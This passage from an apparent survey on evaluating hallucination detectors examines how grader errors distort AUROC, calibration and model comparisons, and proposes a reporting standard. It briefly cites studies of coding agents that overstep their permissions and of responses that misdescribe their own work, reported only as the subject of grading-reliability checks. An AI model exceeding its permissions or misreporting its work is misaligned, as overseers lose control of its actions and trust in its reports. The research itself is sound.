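| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate audits | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

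In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the grader scored Qwen higher. Correcting with shared error rates more than doubled this false lead, with an interval far from zero.

When both models have the same *s* and *l*, *l* cancels and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. Because J is between 0 and 1, dividing by it enlarges the gap without changing its sign, so a shared correction can't repair a comparison that ranks the models in the wrong order. The published figures fit this closely, since −12.7 divided by Qwen's J of 0.38 is about −33.

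Using separate error rates removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful because Gemma's J was so close to 0. PPI++ gave the correct direction with half as many human labels, though its biology interval still did not contain the true gap.

Fiedler recommends checking whether J differs between the models before using shared error rates. In biology, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, a clear sign that the rates should not be shared. In maths, the interval included zero (−0.25 to +0.02), yet the shared correction put Qwen clearly ahead when the models were practically tied. An interval that includes zero may only mean that the audit was too small to detect a difference.

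The biology grader was unusually poor. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, the three language-model graders that saw an answer key had a J of about 0.77, and the correction magnifies errors far less at that level. But exact match had a J of only 0.17 on the same answers.

### Correcting AUROC

Under independent errors, the formula derived earlier for the observed AUROC is easy to invert:

true AUROC = 0.5 + (observed AUROC − 0.5) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

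In the earlier example, a model with 95% accuracy gave 2,000 answers, and the grader had a 3% rate for each kind of error. The detector's observed AUROC is 0.75, *a* is 0.37 and *b* is close to 0, so the formula recovers the true value of 0.90.

However, small mistakes in the estimated error rates have a large effect on the corrected AUROC. If an audit finds that the grader rejected 6 of 200 correct answers, the 95% interval for *s* runs from 1.4% to 6.4%. Over that range, the corrected AUROC goes from 0.82 to above 1, which is impossible.

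Checking all 154 of the grader's rejections by hand would be better in this example, because it would fix every strict error, whether or not the error depended on the detector's scores. About three wrong answers would remain among the accepted ones, and they could shift the AUROC by at most about 0.03. For a weak model, which has few accepted answers, people would check those instead.

The inverted formula fails when errors depend on the detector's scores. In the eight-answer example, a grader rejected the two long correct answers, so *a* is 1/3 and *b* is 0.

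| | Detector L | Detector D |
|---|---|---|
| Observed AUROC | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Corrected by the formula | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| True AUROC | 0.69 | 0.94 |

The formula divides both detectors' margins above chance by the same number, so it keeps the detectors in the wrong order and widens the gap between them. Shared error rates had the same effect in Fiedler's biology comparison.

#### Averaging over graders

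SP-MoJI (Selective Prediction using Mixture of Judges and Instructions) is Ielanskyi and colleagues' name for their average of AUROCs over grading models and prompts. Averaging makes the result depend less on one grader's peculiarities and makes it harder for researchers to pick a grader that suits their detector. But it can't remove a bias that the graders share. If four graders all reject the two long answers in the example, L scores 1.00 and D scores 0.58 under each grader, so averaging changes neither score. Feng and colleagues make the same point about graders that rely on the same incomplete key.

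Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest leaving out questions on which the graders disagree strongly. That removes some bad labels but probably makes the test easier, since the disputed answers are often the difficult ones. Sending the disputed answers to human annotators would keep those questions in the test.

#### Few human labels and many automatic ones

Researchers can avoid assumptions about the grader by computing the AUROC from the human labels in the audit sample. If the audit oversampled some answers, they weight each pair of a correct and an incorrect answer by the product of the two answers' sampling weights.

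The drawback is low precision. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about ±0.06 by a standard approximation. A random sample of 200 answers from a model with 95% accuracy contains only about 10 incorrect ones, which widens the interval to more than ±0.1.

Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend PPI++ to AUROC. Their estimate is

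human AUROC in the audit + ω × (grader's AUROC on all answers − grader's AUROC in the audit).

Here "grader's AUROC" means the detector's AUROC computed from the grader's labels. Suppose a detector scores 0.72 on the audited answers with human labels, 0.93 on the same answers with the grader's labels, and 0.90 on all answers with the grader's labels. The grader's labels inflate the detector's AUROC by about 0.2, but this bias is in both terms inside the brackets, so it cancels. The remaining difference of −0.03 suggests that the audited answers were slightly easier than average for the detector. With ω = 0.5, the estimate is 0.72 − 0.015 = 0.705.

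The method therefore works even if grading errors depend on the detector's scores. Zou and colleagues prove that, with the right ω, the variance of its estimate in large samples is never higher than that of an estimate from the human labels alone. The reduction depends on how strongly each answer's influence on the AUROC under the grader's labels correlates with its influence under the human labels. If that correlation is 0.8 and the full test is much larger than the audit, the variance falls by 64%, so 100 human labels give about the same precision as 280 would alone.

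The basic version of the method requires a random audit, and another version allows unequal chances of selection if they are known. The guarantees hold only for large samples, so they may not apply to an audit with ten incorrect answers. Zou and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and wine ratings, not on graded answers. The same theory should also cover the difference between two detectors' AUROCs, the quantity needed for most comparisons.

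Another method, *ssROC* (Gao, Bonzel and colleagues, 2023), needs no grader. It is applied to medical records, where an algorithm gives each patient a score for having a disease and doctors review only a few charts. It uses the reviewed charts to estimate the probability of disease at each score, fills in that probability for every other patient, and computes the AUROC from the filled-in values. For a detector, the score would be its confidence, and human labels would replace the doctors' reviews.

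The method modestly reduced the number of human labels needed to estimate AUROC. In simulations with 75 to 500 human labels, using it was typically equivalent to having 1.1 to 1.3 times as many labels, and on real records for five diseases, about 1.5 times as many. The method assumes a random audit sample. Gao and colleagues leave comparisons between algorithms to future work.

### Correcting calibration measures

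Hanada and Futami propose a noise-corrected ECE, which replaces each of the grader's labels *g* (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) with

*u* = (*g* − *l*) / (1 − *s* − *l*).

With *s* = 0.20 and *l* = 0.05, an accepted answer counts as 1.27 and a rejected one as −0.07. These values aren't meaningful for a single answer, but their average over a confidence bin estimates the bin's true accuracy. In the earlier example of a perfectly calibrated model, the grader accepted 72.5% of the answers given with 90% confidence. The corrected average is (0.725 − 0.05)/0.75 = 0.90, so the model no longer appears overconfident. The noise-corrected ECE is the usual weighted average of the gaps between confidence and these corrected accuracies.

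The method assumes that *s* and *l* are the same at every confidence level. The small Llama grader in the hedging experiment breaks this assumption badly, since it rejected far more correct answers when they were hedged. Suppose a model gives half its answers plainly, with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, and hedges the other half, with 50% confidence and 50% accuracy. Using the grader's average error rates for both halves gives these results:

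| | Plain answers | Hedged answers | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 70% | 50% | 0.10 |
| Accuracy from raw grades | 82% | 30% | 0.14 |
| Corrected accuracy | 115% | 5% | 0.35 |

The correction makes the ECE much worse than leaving the grades alone. An impossible accuracy such as 115% is a useful warning, but less extreme violations would produce wrong values that look plausible.

Hanada and Futami also show how to estimate the error rates without any human labels, using two graders and two groups of answers, one high-confidence and one low-confidence. In each group, researchers count how often the first grader accepts an answer, how often the second does, and how often both do. That gives six numbers for six unknowns, which are the error rates *s* and *l* for each grader and the true accuracy of each group.

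The calculation requires that the two groups have different accuracies and that the graders' mistakes are independent among correct answers and among incorrect ones. Two language models with the same incomplete key will often reject the same correct answers. The method would treat their agreement as evidence that the answers were wrong and would underestimate both strict error rates, so it suits human annotators better than graders that share a key.

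PPI is safer for calibration when the grader's errors may depend on the model's confidence. The Brier score is an average over answers, so researchers can compute it with the grader's labels on the full test and subtract the average error found in the audit. They can correct the gap between confidence and accuracy within a single bin the same way, but each bin needs enough audited answers.

### Tasks with exactly checkable answers

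Like BigCodeBench and COLLIE, the SALT benchmark by Amit and colleagues needs no answer matching. Programs generate its tasks, which include matrix multiplication, logic, code and translation, so that each has exactly one valid output. The checker divides the output into small units, such as the entries of a matrix, and marks a unit correct only if it is identical to the known answer, so −135 is wrong if the entry should be 135. New tasks are easy to generate, so models can't have memorised them.

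The main results cover more than 50,000 units and over 50 models. Reasoning before answering made models more accurate but made their confidence worse at separating correct units from incorrect ones. Because the labels are exact, grader bias can't explain this result. With answer matching, a biased grader could have produced it, for example by rejecting the longer answers of reasoning models.

The benchmark also separates two kinds of AUROC. One pools the units from all outputs, and the other compares only units within the same output. A detector can do well on the pooled AUROC just by giving low confidence to everything in a hard task, even if it can't tell which parts of an output are wrong.

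Tasks that allow exact checking are less representative of factual question answering. Each SALT task has one correct output, while a factual question usually has many acceptable wordings. Multiplying matrices also requires different abilities from recalling facts, so a detector that finds a model's arithmetic errors may still miss its errors about history.

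## What a report should state about its labels

To judge a detector's results, readers need to know how often the labels behind them are wrong. Few papers report this, and those that do often give only a single agreement figure, which can hide the most important errors.

### What papers report now

Ilia and Aziz surveyed papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language technology, from 2020 to March 2026. They searched the titles for words such as "uncertainty", "confidence" and "calibration", found 600 papers, and narrowed these to 67 by hand. People labelled the answers in 6 of them. Of the other 61, only 14 (23%) compared the grader with human judgments, and Ilia and Aziz could not identify the grader in 7.

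Twenty-six papers used a language model to grade answers, 19 used word overlap, 14 used exact or fuzzy matching and 11 used semantic similarity. Some used more than one method. According to the published list, 8 of the 26 papers that used a language model compared its grades with human judgments. The ROUGE cut-offs in the list range from 0.3 to 0.7, which is wide enough to change the label of many correct answers.

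The search terms did not include "hallucination", so the survey probably missed many papers on detectors. But Ilia and Aziz also looked at a few papers from other venues and found much the same practice.

Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, found a similar gap across text generation. They used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers. Language-model graders appeared in less than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, but only 16% of papers in 2025 validated such a grader against human judgments. That is about a third of the papers with language-model graders if the 16% is a share of all 2025 papers, or about a sixth if it is a share of only the papers that used them.

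### Why one agreement figure is not enough

The simplest figure is agreement, the share of answers on which the grader and the human labels match. It can be high by luck alone when most answers are correct. Cohen's kappa, the chance-corrected agreement quoted in earlier sections, tries to allow for this. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected if the grader and the humans labelled at random, each keeping their own share of "correct" labels, then

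κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ).

Suppose people judge 90 of 100 answers correct, and grader A accepts all 90 along with 8 of the 10 wrong ones. It agrees with the people on 92 answers, so *P*ₒ is 0.92. It accepts 98% of the answers and the people accept 90%, so *P*ₑ is 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.884. Kappa is therefore 0.036/0.116, or 0.31. Grader B also agrees on 92 answers, but it rejects all 10 wrong ones and 8 correct ones.

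| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Strict error rate | 0% | 9% |
| Lenient error rate | 80% | 0% |
| Measured hallucination rate (true rate 10%) | 2% | 18% |
| Expected AUROC of a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90, if errors are independent | 0.87 | 0.72 |

The two graders have the same agreement, but grader A makes the model's error rate look one fifth of its true value, while grader B makes it look almost twice as high as it is. Grader B has the higher kappa, yet it distorts the AUROC far more, because 8 of the 18 answers it labels incorrect are correct. Grader A labels only two answers incorrect, so its AUROC would vary greatly from one sample to the next.

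Kappa also depends on the answering model's accuracy. If a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of incorrect ones, agreement is always 95%, but kappa is 0.90 when the model's accuracy is 50%, 0.63 when it is 95% and 0.26 when it is 99%. With a fixed pass mark such as 0.70, this grader would pass for the weakest model and fail for the other two.

Because of this, some researchers replace kappa when one label is rare. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead. As *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) explains, PABAK depends only on the observed agreement. For two labels it equals 2*P*ₒ − 1, so graders A and B both score 0.84. AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives A 0.91 and B 0.89. Both measures avoid kappa's sharp drop, but they give a high score to a grader that accepts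 80% of wrong answers.

A low kappa can indicate a real problem with a grader even when raw agreement is high. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a grader and the researchers agreed on 102 of 105 labels for whether a response described its own work faithfully. The grader accepted every response, including the three that the researchers judged inaccurate, so kappa was 0. Three cases are too few to usefully estimate how often the grader accepts inaccurate descriptions (the 95% interval is 29% to 100%), but nothing in the sample suggests that it can recognise one.

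*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their permissions, reports kappas of −0.01 and −0.02 for Gemini 3 Flash on two rare kinds of violation. The paper mostly blames the rarity. Rarity can shrink kappa towards zero but can't make it negative, because for two labels

*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ = 2π(1 − π)(1 − *s* − *l*),

where π is the share of answers that are truly correct. Kappa is below zero only if *s* + *l* is above 1, which means that the grader flagged real violations less often than it flagged harmless behaviour. With so few violations, that could be bad luck, but it is not evidence of a good grader.

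Agreement can be higher than kappa even when no label is rare. With two equally common categories, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) nevertheless cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 as an example of one category dominating.

The simplest remedy is to publish how many correct answers and how many incorrect answers the grader accepted and rejected. Readers can then calculate any measure they want from these four counts. *NPCBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, comes close by reporting each grader's sensitivity and specificity alongside kappa and the number of labels of each kind. Its 1,013 labels come from only 54 responses to six patient cases, so the researchers also calculated intervals that treat each case as a unit.

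### Existing recommendations

Fiedler offers the most detailed checklist, for studies that use a language model to measure accuracy. Researchers should:

- say whether the results are raw or corrected, and how;
- treat measuring one model and comparing two as separate tasks;
- give the size of the audit sample and say whether it covers each model;
- give confidence intervals and explain which sources of chance they include;
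- report the grader's sensitivity, specificity and Youden's J, with intervals;
- report how much J differs between the models compared;
- make weaker claims when these checks look bad.

The last item matters because disclosure alone doesn't make a result sound. Fiedler warns against responding to a bad check by choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

The checklist does not cover detectors. For these, Ilia and Aziz recommend also comparing the detector ranking from the grader's labels with the ranking from human labels. They call it "a gamble" to borrow a grader from published work on a different task. Santilli and colleagues likewise recommend checking any language-model grader against human judgments before using it on a new task or dataset.

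A report should also describe its human labels. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* calls for full disclosure of the number of annotators, their expertise and how often they disagreed. The report should also state whether annotators judged agreement with the answer key or factual truth, since these are different standards.

Researchers also need to check the final label, after any grading decisions have been combined or converted. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) combines several grading decisions into one label. The researchers had people check that label because it could be wrong even when most of the separate decisions were right. The same applies to a detector study that takes a majority vote, applies a cut-off or turns "partial" into "incorrect".

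Standards bodies have started to cover automated graders, though less specifically. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a preliminary and voluntary draft with one of its three parts on analysing and reporting results. In July, nine countries and the European Union built on this draft in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They tell evaluators to validate language-model graders against human graders on a representative sample, keep the grader's logs as well as the tested model's, and number each version of an evaluation. They suggest using several graders and prediction-powered inference, but do not ask for separate strict and lenient error rates.

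*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, usefully separates the minimum a report must contain from what earns full credit, and it supplies sample wording. In one sample, three experts regrade a random 10% of the responses, and their grades have an average correlation of about 0.8 with the automatic ones. A detector study needs to report more than a correlation, because a correlation can't show whether a grader is too strict or too lenient.

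### A short standard for detector studies

Seven items would cover the main failures described in earlier sections.

| What to report | A failure that it would expose |
|---|---|
| Grader: exact version, full prompt, settings, cut-off | GPT-5.4 rejected 110 of 166 correct answers under one prompt and 20 under another |
| Answer key: version, date, source of aliases, any repairs | GPT-5.2's accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 33% to 43% after experts revised questions and keys |
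| Strict and lenient error rates, with intervals, for each model and dataset | Exact match rejected 22% to 31% of correct answers from some systems and 82% of InstructGPT's |
| Errors by answer length and detector confidence | Under ROUGE-L labels, answer length had an AUROC of 0.934 and beat every real detector |
| Detector rankings under a second grader and under human labels | Semantic entropy rose from sixth place to first when GPT-4o-mini replaced ROUGE-L |
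| Refusals and ungraded answers: how many, and how the study counted them | Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of questions in one test and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2% |
| Released answers, detector scores and labels | The text of *The Illusion of Progress* contradicts its own table on ROUGE-L's precision and recall |

The third item is separate rates, because a pooled figure can hide a bad result. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, publishes the full table of counts for 300 human-labelled answers, which is more than most studies provide. But all 300 answers come from GPT-5.2, so the table can't show whether the grader makes the same errors on the other models.

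To report errors by length, researchers only need to divide the audited answers into short and long ones. *SciIntBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow research ethics, similarly divides responses by how the request was framed. People labeled 200 responses for each of five framings, and their agreement with the graders was lowest for covert requests, which an overall figure would not have shown.

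To check whether the grader's errors are related to confidence, researchers can take the audited answers that are truly correct, pair each one the grader accepted with each one it rejected, and count how often the accepted answer has the higher confidence. If the grader's errors are independent of the detector, the expected share is one half. A much higher share means that the errors make the detector look better than it is. Researchers can run the same check on the incorrect answers. The check needs a fair number of errors, since with only 10 wrongly rejected answers the share has a margin of error of about ±0.18.

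The fifth item, a second ranking, is needed even when two graders agree on most answers, because the remaining disagreements could favour one method. *AMA-Bench* compared its main grader with four others and treats the comparison as reassurance about its ranking of methods. Agreement was highest with GPT-5.4 (92.8% of answers) and GPT-5.2 (91.8%). Recomputing the ranking with each grader's labels would show directly whether it changes. The second grader should also work differently from the first, so that the two are less likely to share mistakes.

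Releasing data can conflict with keeping a test secret. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping questions or answers private so that models can't train on them. A study with a private test can still release the length, detector scores and labels for each answer, identified only by a code number. That is enough to recalculate every AUROC. Outsiders could not regrade the answers, so they would have to rely more on the study's own audit of its labels.

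### An invented study that follows the standard

Suppose researchers compare two detectors, sequence probability and semantic entropy, on one model's answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The grader accepts 1,640 answers and rejects 300, and the model refuses to answer the other 60 questions. The researchers have people check all the rejected answers and a random sample of 200 accepted ones.

| Item | Entry |
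|---|---|
| Grader | Dated version of a named language model; full prompt in the appendix; temperature 0; one run |
| Answer key | TriviaQA with Wikipedia aliases; download date; no repairs |
| Refusals | 60 of 2,000, left out of all scores; no "cannot judge" verdicts |
| Human labels | Two annotators looked up the facts without seeing the key or grades; kappa 0.86; a third settled disagreements |
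| Rejected answers | 90 of 300 were correct |
| Accepted answers | 4 of the 200 checked were incorrect, so about 33 of all 1,640 |
| Strict error rate | 5.3% (95% interval 5.2% to 5.5%) |
| Lenient error rate | 13.5% (6% to 28%) |
| Strict errors by length | 2% for answers of up to ten words, 13% for longer ones |
| Accepted correct answer has higher confidence than rejected correct answer | Sequence probability 78%, semantic entropy 52% |
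| Release | All answers, detector scores, grades, human labels and sampling weights |

The intervals cover only the uncertainty from checking 200 of the accepted answers. They describe the grader's errors on these 1,940 answers. A claim about new questions would need wider intervals. The strict error rate is precise because people checked every rejection.

The study would then give both detectors' AUROCs under three sets of labels:

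| Labels | Sequence probability | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Main grader | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Second grader | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Human | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The wrong detector ranks first under the main grader because the grader, like sequence probability, is biased against long answers. Sequence probability has the same AUROC under the main grader and the human labels, so an unchanged score does not prove that the labels are good.

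The grader agrees with the human labels on about 94% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.74, so it would have looked good if the researchers had reported only agreement.

### Cost, and a minimum version

Human labels are the main expense. RAND, a research organisation, found that language-model grading matched or beat nonexpert human graders in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the time and cost. Researchers therefore rarely use people to grade a whole test, but grading a sample costs much less. If one judgment takes three minutes, two annotators need 50 hours in total for the 500 answers in the invented study. Repeating this audit for four models on four datasets would take 800 hours, which many research groups can't fund.

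The International Network leaves open what evaluators with few resources should do first. For a detector study, an obvious first step is to report the items that need no annotators, since researchers already have the prompt, counts, scores and labels. Regrading with a string rule costs almost nothing, and regrading with a second language model costs little.

| | Minimum | Fuller version |
|---|---|---|
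| Grader and key | Versions, prompt, settings and cut-off | Also results with an alternative prompt |
| Error rates | 50 accepted and 50 rejected answers from one model and dataset | Separate audit for every model and dataset |
| Length and confidence | Errors among short and long answers | Pairwise check for every detector |
| Rankings | A second, different kind of grader | Human labels, with intervals for the differences |
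| Refusals | Number and treatment | Results with refusals left out and counted as errors |
| Release | Answers, scores and labels | Also the grader's full output, human labels and sampling weights |

The minimum audit takes about ten hours at the same speed. Researchers should run it on their most accurate model, where wrongly rejecting correct answers distorts AUROC most. If 15 of the 50 rejected answers turn out to be correct, the 95% interval for the share of rejections that are wrong runs from 19% to 44%. This estimate is rough, but it shows that the grader is a serious problem for AUROC.

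Ilia and Aziz found that relatively few human labels were enough to tell good graders from bad ones in their tests. Ranking detectors takes many more, since their AUROCs are often close together. A paper that claims its new detector beats the others should therefore meet the fuller version, at least for the models and datasets behind that claim. With only the minimum, researchers can reasonably report that a detector does better than chance, but not that a lead of 0.02 in AUROC is real.
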